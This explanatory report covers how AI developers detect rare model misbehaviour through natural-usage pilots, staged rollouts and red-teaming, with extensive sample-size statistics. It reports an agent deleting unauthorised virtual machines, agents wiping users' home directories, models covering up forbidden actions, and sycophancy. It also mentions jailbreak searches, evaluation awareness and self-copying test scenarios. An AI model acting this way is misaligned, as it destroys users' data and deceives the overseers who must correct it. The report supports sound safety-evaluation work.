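# Natural-usage pilots and adversarial red-teaming as ways to find rare AI misbehaviour

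## What are pilots, staged rollouts and red teams, and what is a rare conduct failure?

Developers of AI models look for rare misbehaviour in two main ways. In a natural-usage pilot, a limited group of people use a model for their own purposes while the developer watches for failures. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs and situations that make the model fail. OpenAI and Anthropic do both. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible. If the failure also appears in a pilot, the developer can get some idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

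OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a new family of models, describes a case from the company's internal use. The model was working as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. A user had authorised it to delete three remote virtual machines, which the user identified by name. It could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that one of the machines might have held unsaved work, and it stopped after the user objected.

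OpenAI's monitor caught this because somebody happened to ask the agent to delete machines it could not find. A red team would have found it only if a tester had thought to set up a task in which a named machine was missing. An outside pilot would have found it only if a participant had brought a similar task and either the participant or a monitor had detected the damage.

### Misconduct, inability and misuse

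A conduct failure is an act or answer by a model that its developer's own rules forbid, such as deceiving a user or deleting data without permission. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its *Model Spec* (2025). An agent must stay within a scope it shares with the user and keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. The document lists deleting files as a side effect, so wiping three machines that nobody named breaks both rules. OpenAI also concedes there that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document, so a breach is not very surprising in itself, and the frequency and severity of breaches matter more.

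A model that tries to do what the user wants but lacks the skill shows inability, not a conduct failure. The *Model Spec* makes roughly this distinction between misaligned goals (a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files) and execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose in an otherwise sensible answer.

Some real cases are hard to classify as either execution errors or conduct failures. A week after the system card came out, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI commented on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Most often, the users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to their computers without a sandbox to confine it. The model tried to point the variable for the home directory at a temporary location, then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux called this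 "an honest mistake", which suggests an execution error. However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connected the deletions to the system card's warning about destructive actions, and the card counts carelessness with such actions as misaligned behaviour. By that standard, the deletions are probably conduct failures, whatever the model was trying to do.

The classification matters in practice because OpenAI's monitor judges misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. That reasoning is likely to show an agent's decision to substitute one machine for another, but it may not show a slip in a command.

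Misuse begins when a user who wants something harmful asks the model for it. If the model complies where the rules require a refusal, the event is both misuse and a conduct failure. It still makes sense to count these events separately from unprompted failures, because their frequency depends on how many people make such requests.

### Who chooses the inputs, who watches, and what the developer can stop

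Internal use usually comes first. Employees choose the inputs to get their own work done. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists several kinds of monitoring: informal attention during ordinary work, automatic offline monitoring of its coding agent, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Offline monitors read the record afterwards, so they find damage without preventing it. The developer can still end a session, withhold the release or halt training, and Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

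In an outside pilot, the developer selects people outside the company to use the model, and they choose the inputs. Anthropic ran one with Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available to certain customers in a limited research preview but not to the general public. The developer observes the pilot through its monitors and participants' reports. It can withdraw access or delay general release, but it cannot undo what an agent has already done on a customer's machine.

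In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, who bring their ordinary requests, and compares them with users who still have the old one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that made the model too eager to please, reports that the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These measures are aggregates, so an agent that deleted one person's files would add only one thumbs-down to the total, and only if that person clicked it. The developer can end an A/B test at any time, but a rare failure will seldom change these aggregates enough to give it a reason to.

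In a staged rollout, the developer releases a model to a growing share of users in steps, and can pause or reverse the release at each step. How much this protects users depends on the pace. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. It watched early use for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began returning users to the older version, which took about 24 hours. The rollout was already complete when the company recognised the problem, so it could no longer limit exposure by pausing. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people before the company found the problem, but it would also have gathered evidence more slowly.

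Human red-teamers choose inputs to make the model fail, and they watch the results themselves. They normally work before release with nothing real at stake, so the developer can still stop everything. OpenAI describes their job as testing robustness against known harms and uncovering new ones. Its experienced staff also spend time just talking to each new model, which the company calls "vibe checks". This is closer to expert sampling than to attack, and does not fit well under either natural-usage pilots or red-teaming.

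An automated red team replaces some of the people with programs, often other models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards across many different requests. People still make many of the decisions. In one search that Anthropic describes, its researchers thought up situations where an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, and ran models through them with Petri, a tool for auditing models in simulated conversations. A human or automatic grader then has to recognise the failure. OpenAI has a similar test for data loss, in which testers put a user's changes in the way of a coding task and check whether the model overwrites them.

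One risk particular to staged situations is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. This may lead the model to behave better than it would in real use. The *Model Spec* tells OpenAI's models to treat side effects as real even when the models are probably in a simulation, which is sensible, but a model can still break that rule.

Deployment simulation lies between the two approaches. The developer replays the opening of real past conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed the method at OpenAI and describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Past users in effect chose the inputs, but automatic graders assess the replies and no user receives them.

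### The failure rate

These arrangements all produce counts of failures, but the counts mean different things because the inputs come from different places. The same input can also get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, because a language model samples its answers at random from a range of possible ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular input produces the failure its elicitation probability. They found that many inputs have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including inputs that the model nearly always refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the same quantity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and object that the usual safety tests leave it out.

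A usage distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that a model meets from a given group over a given period. Write D(x) for the share of input x in that mix and p(x) for its elicitation probability. The failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities, weighted by use:

r = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one agent session in 1,000 involves deleting virtual machines by name, that a name is missing in one of every 100 such sessions, and that the agent then substitutes another machine one time in ten. The failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million sessions. A red team that stages the missing name will see the same model fail in a tenth of its attempts. This is the attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that produce the failure sought. At a cloud company where one session in ten involves deleting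 machines by name, the same model would have a failure rate of one in 10,000 sessions.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail in different ways. Suppose one model fails on every input with a probability of one in a million, while another always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. A pilot that collects one answer per input cannot distinguish them, but the difference matters to a red team. Choosing inputs carefully doesn't help with the first model, whereas a tester who finds the second model's weak spot can reproduce the failure at will. Jones and colleagues report that real risk is often concentrated in the inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities, which makes targeted search more useful.

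### Per reply, per session or per user

A rate also needs a denominator. The unit it counts, called the exposure unit, can be a reply, a conversation, an agent session or a user. OpenAI's published forecasts give rates per 100,000 turns (replies).

If a model fails in one reply out of 100,000 and failures are independent, the probability that at least one of k replies fails is 1 − (1 − r)^k, where r is the failure rate per reply. This is about one in 2,000 for a session of 50 replies, and about one in 100 for a user who receives 1,000 replies in a month. The same model's failure rate can therefore be accurately reported as one in 100,000 replies or as about one in 100 such users per month.

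Failures are seldom independent, though. An agent that falsely claims to have finished a job may repeat the claim for the rest of the session. If each affected session contains ten bad replies on average, only one session in 20,000 is affected instead of one in 2,000. If the failures also recur among the same few users, because only they delete virtual machines, the share of users affected falls too, but those users see far more failures than the average suggests.

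The right unit for counting failures depends on the purpose. For deleted data, the session seems the natural choice, since the loss happens once and the model's later apologies don't add to it. For a model that feeds someone's delusions over several weeks, the user is probably better. Replies are easy to count but suit agents badly because, as Williams and colleagues note, a typical agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls.

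The numerator can also be too low, because monitors, graders and reporting channels can miss failures. Recall is the share of true failures they detect. If recall is one half and there are no false alarms, the measured rate is half the true one. A numerator alone also doesn't give a rate. OpenAI, for example, spoke of a handful of cases of lost home directories and, according to The Decoder, called them extremely rare. Nobody outside the company can turn that into a rate without the number of sessions in full-access mode and some idea of how many victims complained.

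### Discovering, estimating and bounding

Discovering a failure means learning that it exists. One instance is enough, even from a contrived input, as long as something similar could happen in use. In the virtual machines case, OpenAI discovered a problem to work on but did not learn how often it occurred.

Estimation means measuring how often the failure occurs. It requires inputs that represent a stated usage distribution, and enough of them for the failure to appear several times. NIST, the US standards institute, treats this as the role of field testing, which is meant to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. Red-team results alone are not enough to estimate the rate. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its tests on deliberately difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

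Bounding a failure rate means showing that it is below some limit, usually after seeing no failures. This requires a lot of observed use and good reason to believe that the monitor would have detected a failure. A red team that finds no failures has not bounded the rate, because its inputs were not drawn from ordinary use. A pilot with no observed failures shows only that the failure is uncommon among the people who took part, not that it is impossible.

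These distinctions matter partly because a failure that is rare per reply can still happen often. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a developer may test a model on thousands of examples and then release it to answer billions of queries a day. At a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in a million replies happens about a thousand times a day. A test of 10,000 replies drawn from the same use would miss it 99 times out of 100.

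Even a low upper limit on a failure's rate can allow many failures. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They sampled about 700,000 items and assumed that their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new type. At a billion replies a day, a failure just under that limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

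## How much use must be observed to find a rare failure or bound its rate?

The formula for a run of replies also applies to a pilot. If n agent sessions are independent and each contains the failure with probability p, all of them pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the same formula for aircraft software and notes that it is very close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small and n is large. The chance of seeing a failure then depends only on np, the expected number of failures in the sample. If a developer watches 10,000 sessions for a failure that occurs once in 10,000, np is 1 and the chance of seeing it is 63%. For a 95% chance, np has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

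The rule of three uses the same calculation in reverse. If the true failure rate were 3/n, n sessions would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate after n clean sessions. After 10,000 clean sessions, the bound is about 1 in 3,300. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, so a developer who wants 99% confidence uses 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends choosing the confidence level this way for data from an early pilot.

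| Failure rate per session | Chance that 10,000 sessions contain a failure | Sessions for a 95% chance of at least one | Time at 20,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million | 5 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million | 4 years |

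The last column would fit a pilot of 1,000 people who each run 20 sessions a day. After release, a service that answers a billion queries a day produces 30 million replies in about 43 minutes. A pilot would take years to collect that much evidence, but it would do so before the public is exposed.

Using the bound as an estimate has caused problems in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule of three in the medical literature back to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. When a side effect turns up only after the drug is on sale, under regulatory guidance, companies use the rule to assign its frequency, which can make it look more common than it is. The same paper notes that the rule also works within subgroups, which is useful for AI pilots. If only 100 of 10,000 clean sessions involved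 deleting anything, the bound on the failure rate in such sessions is 3 in 100.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no events" report to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If a monitor detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### When the pilot has seen some failures

If k of the n sessions failed, the exact upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have had only a 5% chance. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who introduced it, and it is the value of u that solves

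Σ C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i sessions fail. With k = 0 only the term (1 − u)^n is left, and the formula reduces to the rule of three. For rare failures the answer is close to a fixed number divided by n: 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two, 7.8/n after three and 17/n after ten. These figures put the whole 5% on the upper side. Many statistical packages report a two-sided interval by default, with 2.5% on each side, and its upper end after no failures is 3.7/n.

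One failure in 10,000 sessions gives a best estimate of 1 in 10,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 2,100 and a lower bound of about 1 in 195,000. A single incident in a pilot is therefore compatible with rates that differ by a factor of about 90. A developer who wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 sessions if there are no failures, or 47,000 if there is one. The developer must fix the number of sessions in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes the bound too optimistic.

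Measuring a rate with some precision requires observing many more failures. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), shows that estimating a rate to within a fraction δ of its value at 95% confidence takes about (1.96/δ)² failures. A 20% margin therefore takes about 96 failures. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the developer has to observe about 9.6 million sessions.

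### Seeing enough cases to recognise a pattern

One odd transcript among several hundred thousand is easy to dismiss. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for will usually need several similar cases before they add up to a type of failure. Suppose the auditor needs m cases, and write μ for the expected number, np. The chance of getting too few is

Σ e^(−μ) · μ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to m − 1,

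and the developer needs the smallest μ that brings this down to 5%. For one case the answer is the familiar 3.0. For three cases it is 6.3, and for ten it is 15.7. Expecting exactly ten is not enough, because a sample with ten expected cases contains fewer than ten of them 46% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, an auditor who needs ten cases has to search about 1.57 million sessions, five times as many as it takes to see the failure once.

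A new model may have several unknown types of failure. If there are ten, and the audit has a 5% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 50%. The usual correction relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. Allowing a 0.5% chance of missing each type therefore keeps the chance of missing any of the ten at or below 5%, whether or not the types are related. The expected number of cases needed per type then rises from 15.7 to 20.0. Williams and colleagues used ten cases and up to ten types to set the detection threshold in their audit of ChatGPT traffic.

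Allowing for a hundred types would raise the figure only to about 24. How finely the auditor divides the types matters more than how many there are. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong machine in one session in 200,000 and the wrong folder equally often. If the auditor counts both as careless deletion, that type occurs once in 100,000 sessions. Getting ten examples of each as separate types would take a sample twice as large as getting ten careless deletions.

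### Showing that a fix worked

Suppose the developer has found the failure, changed the model, and wants evidence that the change halved the rate. It runs the old and new versions on the same number of sessions. If the fix did nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either version. If it halved the rate, one third of the failures will come from the new version. The problem is now the same as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads a third of the time, and each failure is a toss. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real halving, the standard approximation gives

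N = [(1.96 · √(1/2 · 1/2) + 0.84 · √(1/3 · 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68 failures.

About 46 of these failures come from the old version and 23 from the new one. At a starting rate of 1 in 100,000, observing that many takes 4.6 million sessions on each version. A developer who stopped at 300,000 sessions each, probably enough to see the original failure at least once, would expect 3 failures from the old version and 1.5 from the new. With numbers this small, the improved version would show at least as many failures as the old one about a third of the time, by chance alone.

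Running this test on real users also requires the developer to let a known failure happen another 46 times, which nobody should do if the failure destroys people's data. If long experience has already established the old rate, the developer can test only the new version, for about as many sessions as would have produced 25 failures at the old rate. However, Kalra and Paddock warn about this shortcut. They treat the death rate for human drivers as known when they calculate that proving a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, but they call the result optimistic because the human rate is an estimate and changes over time. The rate of an AI failure probably changes faster, since people change what they ask of a model as it improves.

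A red team can make the comparison with far less data. If the old version fails one time in ten in a staged situation, about 435 attempts on each version are enough to detect a halving of that rate. But the result applies only to that situation. The new version could have stopped substituting machines there and still do so when a user phrases the request differently.

### Many sessions from few people

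Real sessions are rarely independent. If 50 employees run 200 sessions each, the developer has 10,000 sessions, but each employee keeps working on the same code with the same habits, so someone whose work didn't provoke the failure one day is unlikely to provoke it the next.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. If each person contributes s sessions, it is approximately

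1 + (s − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect for the 50 employees is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, and their 10,000 sessions are worth about 910. The rule-of-three bound weakens from 1 in 3,300 to roughly 1 in 300. In the extreme case where ρ is 1, each person counts once and the sample size is 50. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same sliding scale for benchmark questions that come in related groups.

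If a rare failure affects only a few users and occurs in a share q of their sessions, ρ is approximately q. For example, if 1% of users do work that triggers the failure, and it occurs in 5% of their sessions, the overall rate is 1 in 2,000. Ten thousand independent sessions would almost certainly include a case. A pilot that collects 10,000 sessions from 50 participants will miss it 61% of the time, because none of the 50 will belong to the affected 1%. Giving each participant another thousand sessions would not help. If the affected users instead met the failure once in 1,000 sessions, ρ would be about 0.001, and the pilot's 10,000 sessions would be as informative as more than 8,000 independent ones. Clustering therefore loses the most information when a failure is concentrated in a few users who meet it often.

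*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured ρ for coding-agent sessions grouped by code repository. It was 0.155 for the outcome the paper labels divergence, 0.082 for omission and 0.153 for repair. At 0.155, the 50 employees' sessions would be equivalent to only about 310 independent sessions. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. Neither paper studied rare failures, so these values are only a rough guide.

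Clustering can also be harmless. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference in data from Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, because few prompts appeared more than once. A developer can reduce clustering by recruiting more people and taking fewer sessions from each. With ρ still at 0.05, 10,000 sessions from 5,000 people are equivalent to about 9,500 independent sessions. This design would miss a failure that builds up over weeks of use by one person, so some participants still have to stay for longer.

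### The limits of testing alone

Engineers found this arithmetic discouraging long before anyone applied it to language models. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. That implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so one copy of the system would have to run for more than a million years before testers could expect a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure is still too few to estimate the rate well.

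They then asked whether testers could take a shortcut by extrapolating from past repairs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once its programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

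Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why progress slows down like this. Common faults are found and repaired first, so the ones that remain are rarer, and removing each of them improves the system less. At the 40th failure of a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure; at the 130th, it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. This is a problem for AI developers, who change their models often and by methods much less precise than editing a line of code.

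The best-known version of this argument is about self-driving cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries, and the same fleet could drive that far in two months. Kalra and Paddock also suggest that pilot studies may be an essential step before widespread use.

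Much of this applies to AI, but the problem is not hopeless there, because many of the conduct failures that developers track occur at rates nearer to one in 100,000 than one in a billion. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once on stored inputs. Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when testing can run much faster than real use. If a system receives only one input a month in service, and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, even their extreme target takes just 16 days. They thought this exception irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second or faster. It is more relevant to a chatbot, though an agent that spends hours on a task is much harder to speed up.

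Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject of their 1993 paper on ultrahigh dependability, observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt is then whether the test set-up and the judge of correct behaviour can be trusted. For a language model, this means whether the replayed sessions are realistic and the automatic grader is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others had credited them with one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford.

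*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours a harm rate of p/2 over a rate of p. If p is 1 in 100, 458 clean prompts favour the lower rate by ten to one, and AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to provide that much evidence. If p is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all 520 prompts favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to one, which is almost no evidence. Both figures concern the rate on the benchmark's own prompts, not the rate in ordinary use.

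*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) uses methods that estimate the probability of still rarer events without waiting for them to occur by chance.

### What earlier evidence can add

All of these calculations ignore any earlier evidence about the model, and there usually is some. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what that evidence supports, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the model's failure rate is below the bound, which the rule of three cannot give. The rule's 95% means only that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

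Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with a weak prior, representing a kind of complete ignorance, and sees a system run for some time without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for that long again without failing. A pilot of 10,000 clean sessions would therefore justify only even odds that the next 10,000 will also be clean. A released product that handles a million sessions a day would reach that number in less than 15 minutes.

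Strong priors help, but largely because they assume much of the conclusion. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants to believe, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The observer must start out giving it a 46% chance, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a more useful reply. They object that analysts often choose a complete prior distribution for mathematical convenience, and that with few or no failures in the data the result then depends heavily on assumptions nobody has justified. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this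 statement and uses the one least favourable to the system. If n sessions pass without failure, the confidence that the rate is below a limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of this work, gives a requirement of 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. The lower figure assumes an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than the limit.

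The same calculation for an AI failure shows that prior evidence shortens a pilot substantially only if it already provides close to the required confidence. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and its ambitious goal is a rate of 1 in 10 million. The rule of three requires 300,000 sessions without a failure. The Bayesian method requires 297,000 if the developer starts with 50% confidence that the system meets the goal, 157,000 at 80%, 75,000 at 90%, and none at 95%.

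The conservative method can also make the pilot longer. In the 2019 paper, it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives if the road tests produce deaths at the rate expected of a car near the limit. Those deaths count heavily against the assessor's original optimism, and it takes a great deal of driving to offset them.

So a developer needs good grounds for the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues list kinds of evidence that could justify it for a car: simulation, formal verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Formal verification has no close equivalent for a language model's behaviour, though a sandbox that prevents an agent from deleting files outside one folder comes close for that one failure.

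The record of similar systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a development method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts, if nothing was known about it beforehand. The chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so nine good models in a row would justify a confidence of 10/11, or about 91%, that the tenth will be good. But this assumes that all nine met the goal, which only very large amounts of well-monitored use could show, and that the tenth is the same kind of system as the others. The GPT-4o update that made the model too eager to please followed a long series of earlier OpenAI releases.

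For the same reason, evidence from one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a good prior can reduce the testing a car needs to a feasible amount, but requires the tests to use the same software version that the claim is about. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) relaxes this requirement a little, describing methods that carry over evidence from before a change, given reasons to believe that the change was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a staged deployment limits the early risk while each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next.

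Red-teaming could also inform the prior. In Kaur's analysis, its value depends on how differently an attack performs against acceptable and unacceptable models. If a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones fails against a new model, the odds that the new model is acceptable rise ninefold, and a developer who began at 50% confidence is now at 90%. In the example above, the pilot could then shrink from 297,000 sessions to 75,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the same result would raise the developer's confidence only to 60%, and the pilot would still need about 256,000 sessions. Kaur's rates are illustrative. To measure real ones, a developer would have to try its red team on a range of models whose failure rates in ordinary use it already knew.

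## How do testers' inputs differ from users' inputs?

The sample-size formulas bound the failure rate only for testers' inputs. To draw conclusions about the failure rate for users, a developer needs to know how users' inputs differ from testers'. This applies to pilots as well as red teams, because employees, volunteers and selected customers are not a representative sample of the public.

### Intent and topic

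Red-teamers want the model to fail and most users don't, so the two groups ask for different things. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 or 0.19 for similarity to one another, depending on the method, and just under 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. This gap is not very surprising, since any collection on one subject resembles itself more than it resembles general conversation. But the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both doesn't bring a developer much closer to covering real use.

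Kaur's real queries represent ordinary use, but real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and the benchmarks may resemble those attacks quite well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

*STAR* (2024), a paper on giving red-teamers more specific instructions, compares red-team dialogues with real conversations that its researchers had flagged as undesirable. In red-team dialogues from DEF CON, a hacker conference, the most common themes were the model's training, passwords and other sensitive data, and personal information, including celebrities'. In the flagged real conversations, the most common themes were advice and recommendations, computer code, and refusals.

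Even real prompts can be unrepresentative of normal use if the developer picks ones that caused trouble before, as OpenAI does for its Challenging Prompts tests. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ChatGPT traffic, failures involving violence were rarer, at 13.7 per 100,000 replies compared with 110.2 for sexual content. The test rate was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and 60 times the real rate for sexual content. A developer that used the test results to rank these two problems by frequency would have put them in the wrong order.

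### Who the testers are

A few people often do most of the red-teaming. The red team for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) made 38,961 attacks, and about 15% of its members made about 80% of them. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how many different ideas the team tried.

Groups of real users also differ from one another. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a public collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many queries they sent per day. They trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on a second group's prompts against models trained on that second group. The models trained on the first group lost 88% of these comparisons on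 average.

Prompts also differed by location. Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of prompts using MAUVE, a measure of overlap that runs from near 0 for sets with little in common to near 1 for sets that are much alike. Prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, averaged 0.05, even though all were in English. A few heavy users in each place might account for part of this, because the researchers sampled prompts rather than people. The study also measured the quality of answers from small models, and the quality would probably vary less with a large model trained on everybody's prompts. Still, people who volunteer for a pilot are likely to be early adopters and heavy users, and the study offers some evidence that such people bring different work.

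There is less evidence about language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests models in five Indic languages, points out that earlier work on how models behave when they recognise a test was only in English. A developer whose testers all write in English has no direct evidence about its model's failure rate for users who write in Bengali.

Even a large sample from a live service can leave out many users. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but they excluded OpenAI's employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, software that calls the models directly, the Codex coding agent, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats. They also excluded people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone who opens a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom is therefore missing from the sample, and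 may well ask different questions from the users who are included.

Pilots with outside customers can cover an even narrower range of uses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, customers in the model's limited preview could use it only for cybersecurity. Even a long period of such use without trouble will provide almost no evidence about how the model treats a lonely teenager.

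A small group of testers is safer but provides less variety. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small testing group for 24 hours before letting it act as an agent inside the company. In a later review, the company said that limiting access to a few people was in tension with testing the model in as many different settings as it would meet in internal use.

### Session length, tools and permissions

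Many safety tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) contrasts this with real use through the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the tester tells the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. In the realistic version, an agent receives a workspace containing a chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file browser and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's update. Nobody tells the agent that it could copy itself or asks whether it will.

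The agent in the second version has to work out the important fact for itself, and it can take many actions besides answering yes or no. Its actions also change what it sees next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that, for these reasons, a model's answers to a questionnaire are unlikely to represent its behaviour as an agent, though they describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

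Red-teamers can give a model real tools, which removes much of this difference, but they seldom give it everything a user would. For example, a careful tester who always sandboxes the agent never creates the kind of full-access session in which GPT-5.6 most often deleted users' files. Anthropic also reports that very long sessions are hard for its automated auditor to fake.

Pilots involve real tools and long sessions, but their permissions may differ from the public's. A company's engineers probably keep backups and know which warnings to take seriously. Anthropic's monitors found clear cases of earlier versions of Mythos Preview covering up a forbidden action in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding agent. The company cautions that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use.

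### Change over time

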